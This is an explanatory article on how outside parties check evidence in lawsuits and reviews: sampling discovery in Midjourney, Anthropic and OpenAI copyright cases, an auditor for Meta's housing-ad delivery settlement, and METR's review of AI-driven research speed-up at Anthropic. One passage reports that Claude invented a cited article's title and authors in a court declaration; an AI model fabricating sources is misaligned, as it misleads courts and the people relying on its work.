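If a bucket holds fewer than 385 jobs, Midjourney hands over all of them. Each job comes with its prompt, its files and more than twenty other fields. Some fields show whether Midjourney's systems flagged or hid the result, and one identifies the earlier job the subscriber was building on.

Two more documents let the studios check the draw. Responsible staff must sign a certificate that they followed the method, used the real identifiers from the database, and excluded nothing except under the agreed rules. Midjourney must also give the studios a list of every identifier in the bucket with its hash, but without prompts or pictures. The studios can then recompute the hashes, sort them and confirm that they received the lowest 385. Without the list, Midjourney could skip an embarrassing job and hand over the 386th in its place, and the studios would not notice. The list also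 shows the size of the bucket, which the studios need to turn a percentage into a number of jobs. In Minerva26's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026), Twigger writes that she had not seen such a list before.

### What the studios still have to trust

Midjourney runs the keyword search and makes the list, and the studios cannot recompute either. A subscriber who asks for "a tall villain in a black helmet and cape" may get Darth Vader without naming him, and the search will not put that job in the Darth Vader bucket. Keyword filters miss relevant documents in the same way during document review.

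If Midjourney leaves a matching job off the list, the studios can prove it only if they know about the job from another source. They know about the jobs they ran to generate images for their complaints, but Midjourney would be most careful to include those. Jobs from accounts that Midjourney does not connect with the studios would be a better test. If Midjourney had left out 5 percent of jobs at random, 60 such jobs would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing one.

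A deliberate omission could be much smaller and do more damage. SHA-256 is public and the identifiers already exist, so Midjourney can work out which jobs the method will select before it hands over the list. Suppose a bucket holds a million jobs, 70 percent of them show the character, and Midjourney wants the sample to show only 50 percent. About 448 of the 640 jobs with the lowest hashes will show the character. If Midjourney left 255 of those 448 off the list, about half of the 385 jobs that then had the lowest hashes would show the character. The list would still have 999,745 entries, all with correct hashes, and 60 test jobs would almost certainly include none of the omitted ones.

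The parties could have prevented this by finalizing the list first. Midjourney would hand over the list, the studios would then announce a random number, and both sides would add that number to every identifier before hashing. Midjourney could not predict which jobs the method would select, so it would have to leave out about 400,000 jobs to get the same result, and a handful of test jobs would reveal the omission.

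Nothing suggests that Midjourney has cheated. To submit a doctored list, its staff would have to sign a false certificate in a federal lawsuit. The legal risk of doing that is the studios' main protection, and it would exist without any hashing.

The studios have more protection for public jobs. Before producing the sampled files, Midjourney must give them a report of every public job in each bucket, with its prompt and other details. The studios can compare the report with the public website and ask for files no longer available there. Midjourney must produce the sampled files from its own systems even if the public links are dead.

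A later order in the case, covering training data, also makes someone responsible for the data being complete. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026), Midjourney must identify every place where it stores the data used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model, and copy all of that data into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. A named person must swear under penalty of perjury that Midjourney excluded nothing, and the studios can question that person under oath. The studios' experts will therefore not have to keep their work on the developer's machine, as the news publishers suing OpenAI had to.

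### Where 385 comes from

Suppose a share p of the jobs in a bucket really shows the character, and someone draws n jobs at random. The share in the sample will usually differ a little from p. The standard deviation of that difference is √(p(1 − p)/n), and in about 95 percent of samples the difference is smaller than 1.96 standard deviations. To keep it within a margin e, set 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) equal to e and solve for n:

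n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Nobody knows p beforehand, so statisticians use one half, the value that requires the largest sample. With a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 384.16, which rounds up to 385. A margin of two points requires a sample of about 2,400, a common size in document review.

The formula for the sample size does not include the size of the bucket. A correction for small collections would reduce the sample from 385 to 382 in a bucket of 50,000 jobs and would not change it in one of 50 million. But the margin of error applies to the percentage, so the uncertainty in the number of jobs grows with the bucket. If 70 percent of the sample shows the character, the estimated total is 35,000 jobs, give or take about 2,500, in the smaller bucket and 35 million, give or take about 2.5 million, in the larger one.

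The parties agreed that experts may make such estimates and that nobody may argue that the sample is unrepresentative. Midjourney can still dispute whether any particular picture infringes. Twigger doubts that the estimates will determine how much Midjourney would owe if it lost, because statutory damages in US copyright law depend on the number of works infringed, not the number of copies.

### When the records that matter are rare

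A margin of five points is useful if most of the jobs in the Darth Vader bucket show Darth Vader, but not for something that happens once in 10,000 jobs, such as, perhaps, a near-exact copy of a film frame. The chance that none of the 385 sampled jobs is such a copy is 0.9999³⁸⁵, or about 96 percent. A bucket of five million jobs would contain 500 of these copies, and the studios would probably see none of them.

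| Share of jobs that matter | Chance that a sample of 385 contains none | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 percent | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 68 percent | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96 percent | about 30,000 |

If the studios find none, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true share is below about 0.8 percent. The bucket of five million could still contain nearly 39,000 such jobs.

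Twigger also warns about rare records, citing a document review case in which a sample of 383 contained only eight relevant documents and the estimate could be anywhere from 35 to 97 percent. That range is easy to misread. It fits an estimate of recall, the share of relevant documents the review found, if the review had found six of the eight. The range for how common relevant documents are is much narrower. Eight in 383 is about 2 percent, and the true share probably lies between 0.9 and 4 percent. In a bucket of five million jobs, that is still 45,000 to 200,000 jobs.

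For public jobs, the studios can search the full report for rare cases and ask for the files. For stealth-mode jobs outside the sample, they have only identifiers and hashes, from which they can learn nothing about the pictures. They kept the right to seek more discovery, but Midjourney would have to agree to it or the judge would have to order it.

### One million records or 24.5 million

The music publisher Concord and others are suing Anthropic over song lyrics that its model Claude learned and reproduced. In March 2025 the court ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample from hundreds of millions of Claude prompts and answers. Few users ask for lyrics, so both sides assumed a rate of 0.006 percent, or six records in 100,000. They also agreed on 95 percent confidence, but their proposed sample sizes differed by a factor of more than 20.

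With such a rare event, the margin has to be relative to the rate itself. A relative margin of 25 percent means that an estimate of six in 100,000 could be off by 1.5 in either direction. In Chen (2025), *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, one of the company's data scientists used the version of the formula for relative margins, which for a relative margin E is:

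n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (E² × p)

| | Relative margin | Sample | Lyrics records expected in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 25 percent | 1 million | about 60 |
| Publishers' proposal | 5 percent | 24.5 million | about 1,470 |
| Court's order | about 11.3 percent | 5 million | about 300 |

The formula itself gives 1,024,365 records for Anthropic's margin and about 25.6 million for the publishers'. The publishers may have allowed for the limited size of the collection. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of lyrics records, shown in the last column. An estimate based on 60 lyrics records is uncertain by about a quarter, regardless of whether the sample contains a million other records or a billion.

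In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers argued that some of the most important events were even rarer than 0.006 percent, such as Anthropic's founder using Claude to look for their lyrics. Anthropic replied that the publishers had accused it of massive infringement but now treated lyrics requests as extremely rare. Both arguments have some force, but neither side's sample is well suited to finding one person's searches. Searching the founder's account would be quicker and could settle the question.

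Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen chose five million records in the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025). The experts had agreed at the hearing that any margin from 10 to 25 percent was statistically valid. Her margin of 11.3 percent is such an odd figure that she probably started with a round number of records and calculated the margin from it. She also struck out the paragraph in which Chen defended the 25 percent margin. Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format a citation in it, and Claude had invented the article's title and authors. The judge wrote that this hurt the credibility of Chen's whole declaration.

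Half the records had to come from the 27 days up to the day the publishers sued, and half from the following five months. That lets the publishers compare the two periods, but each half should contain only about 150 lyrics records, so the margin of error for each is closer to 16 percent. Van Keulen required random selection from each period, but her order gave the publishers no way to check that the selection was random.

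### Twenty million private conversations

The news publishers suing OpenAI wanted ChatGPT conversations that reproduced their articles. OpenAI compresses old conversations and cannot search them without decompressing billions, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, later asked the court for 120 million, and accepted 20 million in August.

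According to OpenAI (2025), the publishers chose the conversations themselves from a list of metadata that the company supplied, whereas Twigger says that nothing shows the publishers how OpenAI chose them. Even on OpenAI's account, the publishers had to trust that the list was complete. Anyone can calculate the margin of error for a sample of 20 million, which Twigger calls a negotiating number. The publishers estimated that between one and six conversations in 100,000 involved their content, so the sample should contain between 200 and 1,200 of these. The relative margin is about 14 percent for 200 and 6 percent for 1,200.

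In October the publishers asked for all 20 million conversations, and OpenAI objected that this would mean handing over the private conversations of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. It proposed to search the sample for keywords and for passages shared with the publishers' articles, and to produce only the matches. Software classifiers would measure how people used ChatGPT in the other conversations. OpenAI was removing names, contact details and identifying numbers, but this would leave medical details, trading strategies and confidential source code. It pointed out that in 2006 two New York Times reporters had identified an AOL user from supposedly anonymous search queries, and that the court had protected the Times's own chat logs.

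Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In her first order, Wang (2025) wrote that the company had not explained why removing identifying details and the confidentiality order in the case were insufficient. She also cited *Concord*, in which Anthropic had to hand over its whole sample. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered to hand it over. Wang refused to reconsider in December, adding that conversations without any trace of the publishers' articles were also relevant because OpenAI's fair use defence relies partly on what else people do with ChatGPT. She noted that the sample was already a small part of the tens of billions of logs. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations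 to news outlets* (2026).

Wang's point about fair use explains why the publishers should see some unrelated conversations, but it is a weaker reason for giving them 20 million, because a random 20,000 would show how common any ordinary use is to within one percentage point. The flaw in OpenAI's proposal was that the publishers would have had to trust searches and classifiers that the company ran itself.

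A sample like Midjourney's might have met both concerns. OpenAI could have produced the matches, plus a sample of 100,000 of the remaining conversations that the publishers could verify by hash. If six in every 100,000 conversations were relevant and the search had missed half of them, the sample would have had a 95 percent chance of containing at least one relevant conversation. The publishers could then have demanded a better search, and more than 99 percent of the conversations would have stayed private.

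### Records missing from the database

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered. They date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they may be more useful to the publishers than later conversations. If they were missing from the metadata list, the publishers could not have picked any for their sample. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them.

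A court can sometimes test whether deletions would remove relevant evidence, if it acts while the records still exist. Wang had wondered whether people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete their conversations, and in May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to preserve data it would normally have deleted. The next month OpenAI drafted a test, set out in the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Order Re Conversation Data Sampling* (2025). It would draw five million records at random from a month of preserved data, and another five million from the same month without the deleted and temporary chats. It would count how often each sample mentioned the publishers, their websites or the word "paywall", and give the publishers only the counts. A higher count in the first sample would suggest that deletions had removed relevant evidence. But if the search terms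 were as rare as lyrics requests on Claude, each sample would contain only about 300 matches. Chance alone could then produce a difference of 16 percent, so the test would detect only larger differences.

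## An outside reviewer for an advertising algorithm: United States v. Meta

The copyright owners in these lawsuits sampled records of what a service had already done. In *United States v. Meta*, the Justice Department and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed on numerical targets that a running system would have to meet for years, and on an outside firm to check its compliance every four months.

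The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination based on race, sex and several other characteristics. In June 2022 the Justice Department filed a complaint alleging that Meta let advertisers choose audiences for housing ads by those characteristics, and that Meta's algorithms also relied on them when deciding who saw an ad. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled at once. According to the department's page on the case, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed. It also stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that built audiences resembling their existing customers, and developed the Variance Reduction System.

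Limits on advertisers' choices would not have been enough, because Meta's own auction also affects who sees an ad. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains how. Whenever there is room for an ad in someone's feed, Meta runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. It multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad, and adjusts for the ad's quality. The ad with the highest total is shown. If women have clicked on ads for a certain kind of flat more often than men, an ad for that kind of flat will win more auctions for women's attention, even if the landlord aimed it at everyone in the city.

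### How the system measures and corrects a skew

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines an ad's eligible audience as every user who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the users who were shown the ad. The system compares the two by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. Users who saw more ads of any kind count for more in the eligible audience, because they have more chances to see the ad.

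Suppose a landlord's ad produced these figures:

| Group | Share of eligible audience | Share of times the ad was shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 percent | 70 percent | 10 points |
| Hispanic | 15 percent | 12 percent | 3 points |
| African American | 15 percent | 9 percent | 6 points |
| Other | 10 percent | 9 percent | 1 point |

The differences add up to 20 percentage points, and the settlement calls half of that, 10 percent, the variance. Meta would have to move 10 of every 100 impressions (single showings of the ad) from one group to another to match the eligible audience.

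The system makes the correction by adjusting the bid. For example, Meta might bid $10 on the landlord's behalf for a click from a man who has a 2 percent chance of clicking. That makes the bid worth 20 cents, and the quality score adds 5 cents, so the ad's total of 25 cents loses to a rival ad worth 28 cents. If men have been seeing too little of the landlord's ad, the system might multiply the bid by 1.2, which raises the total to 29 cents and wins the auction.

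The model that decides whether to raise or lower a bid receives the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. The 2025 thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* points out that if the system works, the effect is the same as if it had used those attributes directly.

### Estimating race without keeping a record of it

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but does not keep their race in its user database. To estimate totals by race, it uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a common method that combines a person's surname with census figures for the area where they live. Suppose that 60 percent of Americans with a certain surname are White, 30 percent are Black and 10 percent belong to other groups. A person with that surname lives in an area that is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's White adults, 5 in 100,000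 of its Black adults and 1 in 100,000 of the rest. Multiplying the figures gives weights of 60, 150 and 10, so the chance that this person is Black is 150 out of 220, or 68 percent. Meta uses a cut-off of 50 percent, so it would count this person as Black.

To protect individuals, Meta works only with group totals and adds random noise to the race totals, a technique called differential privacy. Without noise, someone could compare two totals that differ by one user and learn that user's estimated race. Meta also makes no estimate when an ad's audience has fewer than ten people or when an area has fewer than 100 adults, and it leaves those impressions out of the race figures.

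These protections also limit what anyone can check. The reviewer received no data on individual users, because Meta had none for the periods under review.

### Agreeing on the numbers

The two sides signed the settlement before they had chosen any thresholds. Meta was to show the department its system's test results each month while it worked on proposing them. Without an agreement on thresholds, the settlement would have lapsed at the end of 2022 and returned both sides to their earlier positions. The final agreement is dated January 6, 2023. The thresholds probably reflect what Meta's system could achieve in those tests, since a figure as specific as 91.7 percent is unlikely to come from a principle of fairness.

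The thresholds rose in three stages during 2023. Each threshold, which the agreement calls coverage, is the share of housing ads whose variance must not exceed 5 or 10 percent. The table gives the thresholds for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and the results for two later periods.

| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onwards | Result, September–December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
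|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10 percent | 82.6 | 87.2 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| Sex, within 5 percent | 73.2 | 79.1 | 84.5 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| Race, within 10 percent | 72.2 | 76.1 | 81.0 | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| Race, within 5 percent | 54.3 | 57.5 | 61.0 | 63.4 | 68.8 |

A second set of slightly lower thresholds covers all ads with at least 300 impressions. Meta met every threshold in both periods, though in late 2023 it cleared one by only 1.2 points. The agreement allows some ads to miss the 10 percent mark for race, and about one in seven of the larger ads did so even in the better period.

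### What Guidehouse could examine

Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse. The Justice Department had to consent, and a judge would have chosen if the two sides had disagreed. A firm that had worked for either side on this matter was ineligible, and the reviewer had to disclose any other work for them in the previous five years. Nothing in the agreement stops Meta from hiring the firm for something else later, so the consent requirement and the disclosure rule are the main protections against a reviewer who wants to please the client.

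Meta must give the reviewer the information "necessary to verify compliance" with the thresholds. If Meta and the reviewer disagree about what is necessary, the question goes to the parties and eventually to the judge. Meta can mark information confidential, and the reviewer may then share it only with the government. Every four months the reviewer either verifies the result or explains in detail why it cannot. After two failures in a row, either side can start a dispute procedure that ends in court.

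For each ad, Guidehouse received a disguised identifier, the dates the ad ran, and the number of impressions by group in the eligible and actual audiences. It recalculated the variance of every ad and then the coverage. Its figures matched Meta's exactly on all eight measures, both in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), issued on March 1, and in its October report of the same title. An exact match is expected when two parties apply the same formula to the same table. It rules out an arithmetic error but not a wrong count in the table.

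Guidehouse's other, more useful test matched 10 million invented users, with surnames, postal areas and sexes, to 10,000 invented ads. Meta measures each eligible audience from a sample of up to 6,000 users, so it ran the data through its own sampling process, and Guidehouse drew separate samples to compare. Guidehouse found no bias in Meta's selection. But while looking into the results, Meta discovered that its live software had been returning samples that were too small. In data from late November and December 2023, about one sample in ten held less than three quarters of the users requested. Meta had designed the software to raise an alert if more than one in a hundred fell that short.

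Guidehouse concluded that the fault did not change the verdict. It treated 385 users as a large enough sample, with the same five-point margin of error as in *Disney v. Midjourney*. That standard is generous for testing whether an ad's variance is below 5 percent, because the error can be as large as the threshold. A full sample of 6,000 has a margin of about 1.3 points. However, very few samples were as small as 385, and random error probably counted against Meta more often than for it, because it tends to make a well-matched ad look skewed.

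By the October report, Guidehouse was handling doubtful data better. It assumed that every ad with a badly undersized sample, or with impression totals that did not agree, had failed. Coverage fell by at most 0.8 points and Meta still passed, so the problems Guidehouse knew about could not have changed the outcome.

The firm could not do the same for ads missing from the table. The figures cover only ads that Meta identified as housing ads and that had at least 300 impressions. In 2023 an ad also had to begin and end within the same four-month period, so one that ran from April 20 to May 10 appeared in no report. From 2024 an ad counted in the period in which it ended. In its review of early 2024, Guidehouse also noted that Meta had not fully counted some ads tagged in more than one special category. Meta had to report how many housing ads its detection process missed, but it based that figure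 on a sample it drew and judged itself.

### What the agreed metric leaves out

The complaint alleged discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability, family status and national origin, but the thresholds cover only race and sex. They also take the advertiser's targeting as given. If a landlord aims an ad at a mostly White area and Meta delivers it evenly there, the variance is zero. The settlement addresses that problem separately by limiting the targeting choices available to housing advertisers.

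An ad can also pass under the formula while completely excluding a group. Suppose 10 percent of the eligible audience is African American, and Meta shows the ad to none of them and gives their impressions to White users. The variance is 10 percent, so the ad passes at that level. It would fail at the 5 percent level, but nearly four in ten of the larger ads are allowed to fail at that level for race.

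Errors in estimating race can also make a skew look smaller. If there were only two groups and the surname method misclassified a fifth of each as the other, a true variance of 10 percent would be measured as 6 percent. Random noise increases the measured variance, and Guidehouse reported Meta's evidence that the privacy noise did so on average, but noise does not cancel this kind of error.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough critique in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They object that the metric counts impressions rather than people. Meta could show an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the settlement would treat men and women as equally served. The metric also gives every ad the same weight, whether it had 1,000 impressions or a million. They estimate from 32,867 political ads that if Meta let the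 largest 19 percent miss the 10 percent mark for race, as the thresholds permit, 79 percent of all impressions would escape the correction.

They offer this as a hypothetical, and nothing suggests that Meta did it. Guidehouse's results show somewhat better coverage for ads above 1,000 impressions than for the whole group, but that split is too coarse to show what happened to the very largest ads. Guidehouse had the impression counts for each ad and could have checked easily. But its job was to verify the thresholds, and the agreement entitled it only to the information needed for that.

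### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues also tested the system without Meta's help. They bought pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair to be a housing ad, which switches the system on. None of the ads was really for housing, because Meta would then have required the label on both. They were for things like golf, a hair product and university courses, and the researchers aimed them at North Carolina voters, whose race and sex appear in public records.

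In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with the system on. Their test therefore shows that the system delivers very different ads to audiences with a similar racial mix, but not that the mix is the right one.

On average, ads run with the system on reached 9.8 percent fewer people and cost 12 percent more per person reached. In four of six comparisons with the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it, so the gap narrowed without either group gaining. The researchers blame the way Meta built the system, because an alternative they tried, which splits the ad's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost. But the housing label may also have other effects, since Meta had promised to remove features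 linked to protected characteristics from the models that deliver housing ads, which might make them worse at finding people who click. The agreement did not require Meta to report costs to Guidehouse, so Guidehouse's reviews could not have caught the problem, whatever the cause.

The comparison with job and credit ads is more telling. Meta extended the system to these voluntarily, with no agreed threshold and no reviewer. The researchers ran the hair product ad under each label, three times each:

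| Label on the ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65 percent |
| Employment or credit | 55–60 percent |
| Housing | 43–44 percent |

This result comes from one ad, but the difference is large and appeared in every repetition. The system seems to have done much more where Meta had promised to meet a numerical target and someone was checking. That is a good argument for the settlement, despite the weaknesses of its metric. The advocacy group Upturn based its explainer, *Evaluating Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025), on the researchers' criticisms.

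Meta's main defence is that nobody has settled what fairness should mean in a personalised advertising system. Its engineers Tripathi, Gahagan and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that many definitions could apply. Meta adds that even standards organisations have struggled to set clear expectations, and that it could not wait for a consensus before acting. That justifies starting with an imperfect metric, but it is a weaker reason for keeping one for four years, because the two sides could amend the agreement together at any time. Changing a threshold would still be difficult, since each side would want something in return.

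### After the settlement's term

The settlement's four-year term ended on June 27, 2026, and neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from October 2024 with an update that December. The agreement requires the reviewer to report to the government and Meta but does not require anyone to publish the results, so the reviews may have continued without being published. Imana and colleagues still described Guidehouse as the current reviewer in June 2025.

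Meta does not seem to have said whether it still runs the system. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' policies, shows that Meta's help pages still had special rules for housing ads in September, but those rules don't cover how Meta delivers the ads. The Fair Housing Act still applies. The department gave up its claims over the conduct in its complaint as it stood in 2022, and promised not to sue over related matters during the agreement's term. The department could now sue over anything Meta has done since, although the agreement no longer requires Meta to keep the data it gave Guidehouse.

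Outsiders could check whether the system is still on without that data. Imana and colleagues bought their ads as ordinary customers for $20 each, so the 36 pairs in their main experiment would have cost at most $1,440. If ads labelled as housing now go to the same people as the unlabelled copies, Meta has probably switched the system off or weakened it.

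## METR's review inside Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine how much its own AI was speeding up its research. Unlike Guidehouse, which had an agreed formula, they had no agreed measure to apply, and Anthropic thought much of the evidence would help its competitors.

The outsiders came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. Anthropic is the inspected party and METR is the neutral intermediary. There is no single checking party, because the review did not arise from a lawsuit or treaty. Regulators, rival labs and anyone else who has to decide how far to believe Anthropic want the assurance.

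They care because labs use their models to build better models, and if each generation speeds up the next, a lab could advance too fast for the people overseeing it to keep up. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that two conditions must hold for the threshold to be met. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI, rather than more computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

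### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

The review ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic supplied scores for unreleased models and the date each model became available to most employees. Outsiders can otherwise plot progress only by launch date, and a model may have been helping with research inside the company well before its launch. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

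METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models. Records are probably better evidence for a question about speed, because trying out one model shows little about a trend over two years. But METR had to rely on Anthropic's files, much as Judge Parker relied on New York City's letters in *Winfield*, although METR saw far more and could question the people who had produced the figures.

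### How METR arrived at "about twice"

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score designed by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimates that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, it rose as much in the 12 months after October 2025 as it would have in nearly 23 months at the earlier pace.

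The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst handles the data, as Bot Mutiny's summary of the figures shows:

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

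According to Brinsa, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. A rise from 90 to 95 percent correct could be a small improvement or a huge one, depending on how hard the last questions were. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so METR could not just pick the best one. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes the problem worse.

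METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the earlier period. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the answer. It is uncertain how far the gains extend to messier work.

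METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of it by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this figure little weight because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run.

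If the overall rate doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic's threshold requires the total rate to double and AI to be a plausible cause, so an AI contribution of 1.8 times may be enough. The choice of baseline matters more. METR compared the present with a 19-month period, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In the invented example, if the score had once risen by a sustained 1.3 points a month, the current rate of 1.9 points would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

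Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An outsider would need Anthropic's best earlier rate, measured the same way, to decide who is right.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by explaining its redaction terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers.

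METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence that METR saw but could not describe included:

- key intermediate measures
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods as opposed to computing power
- details of bottlenecks and of forecasts

The table shows readers what kinds of information are missing. For example, they can see that METR had estimates of algorithmic progress, and so did not infer everything from benchmark scores, but not what those estimates were. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

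The missing material on bottlenecks is a serious loss. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Some readers have relied heavily on that finding. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. That extrapolation depends on no bottleneck slowing progress, and the public cannot examine the details of what METR looked at.

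According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the material had commercial value and could help rivals speed up their own research. This is a better argument than most companies have for secrecy, because if faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could cause some of the harm that the review is meant to warn about.

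### Reading a conclusion without its evidence

Readers can see only the evidence that Anthropic left in and must rely on METR's judgement of the rest. Comparing the visible evidence with METR's conclusions gives some idea of how much the hidden evidence contributed. The visible benchmark analyses allow a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. These ranges measure different things, but they are about equally wide, so the hidden evidence cannot have determined the speed-up precisely. METR also wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The hidden evidence probably mattered more for the cause of the speed-up and the lack of bottlenecks, which benchmark scores cannot show. The rough doubling therefore deserves more trust than the 80 percent.

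The evidence left in a redacted report can also mislead, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose METR had seen 12 measurements, eight pointing to a doubling and four to a much smaller change, and Anthropic removed seven of the eight because they described its best methods. Readers would see one measurement for a doubling and four against, and might think METR was wrong to conclude there had been a doubling. METR saw all 12, so its conclusion would be a better guide than the remaining evidence, but only if METR is competent and honest and Anthropic showed it everything relevant.

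The recall figures in *Walgreen* were convincing because they hurt the side that produced them. It is harder to tell which answer Anthropic wanted from METR. A finding that AI has doubled its pace might bring stricter safety duties under its own policy and more pressure from politicians. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a company that is speeding up. The finding also supports the case of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called on the industry in September to slow down. So it is difficult to say that the finding was unwelcome to Anthropic.

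A stronger reason to value the review is that METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In a public report on the risks of its models in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

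No reader of the public report could have discovered that. Both versions were defensible, and Anthropic had not lied, but "not yet" suggests that the company was well short of a line it privately thought it might have crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

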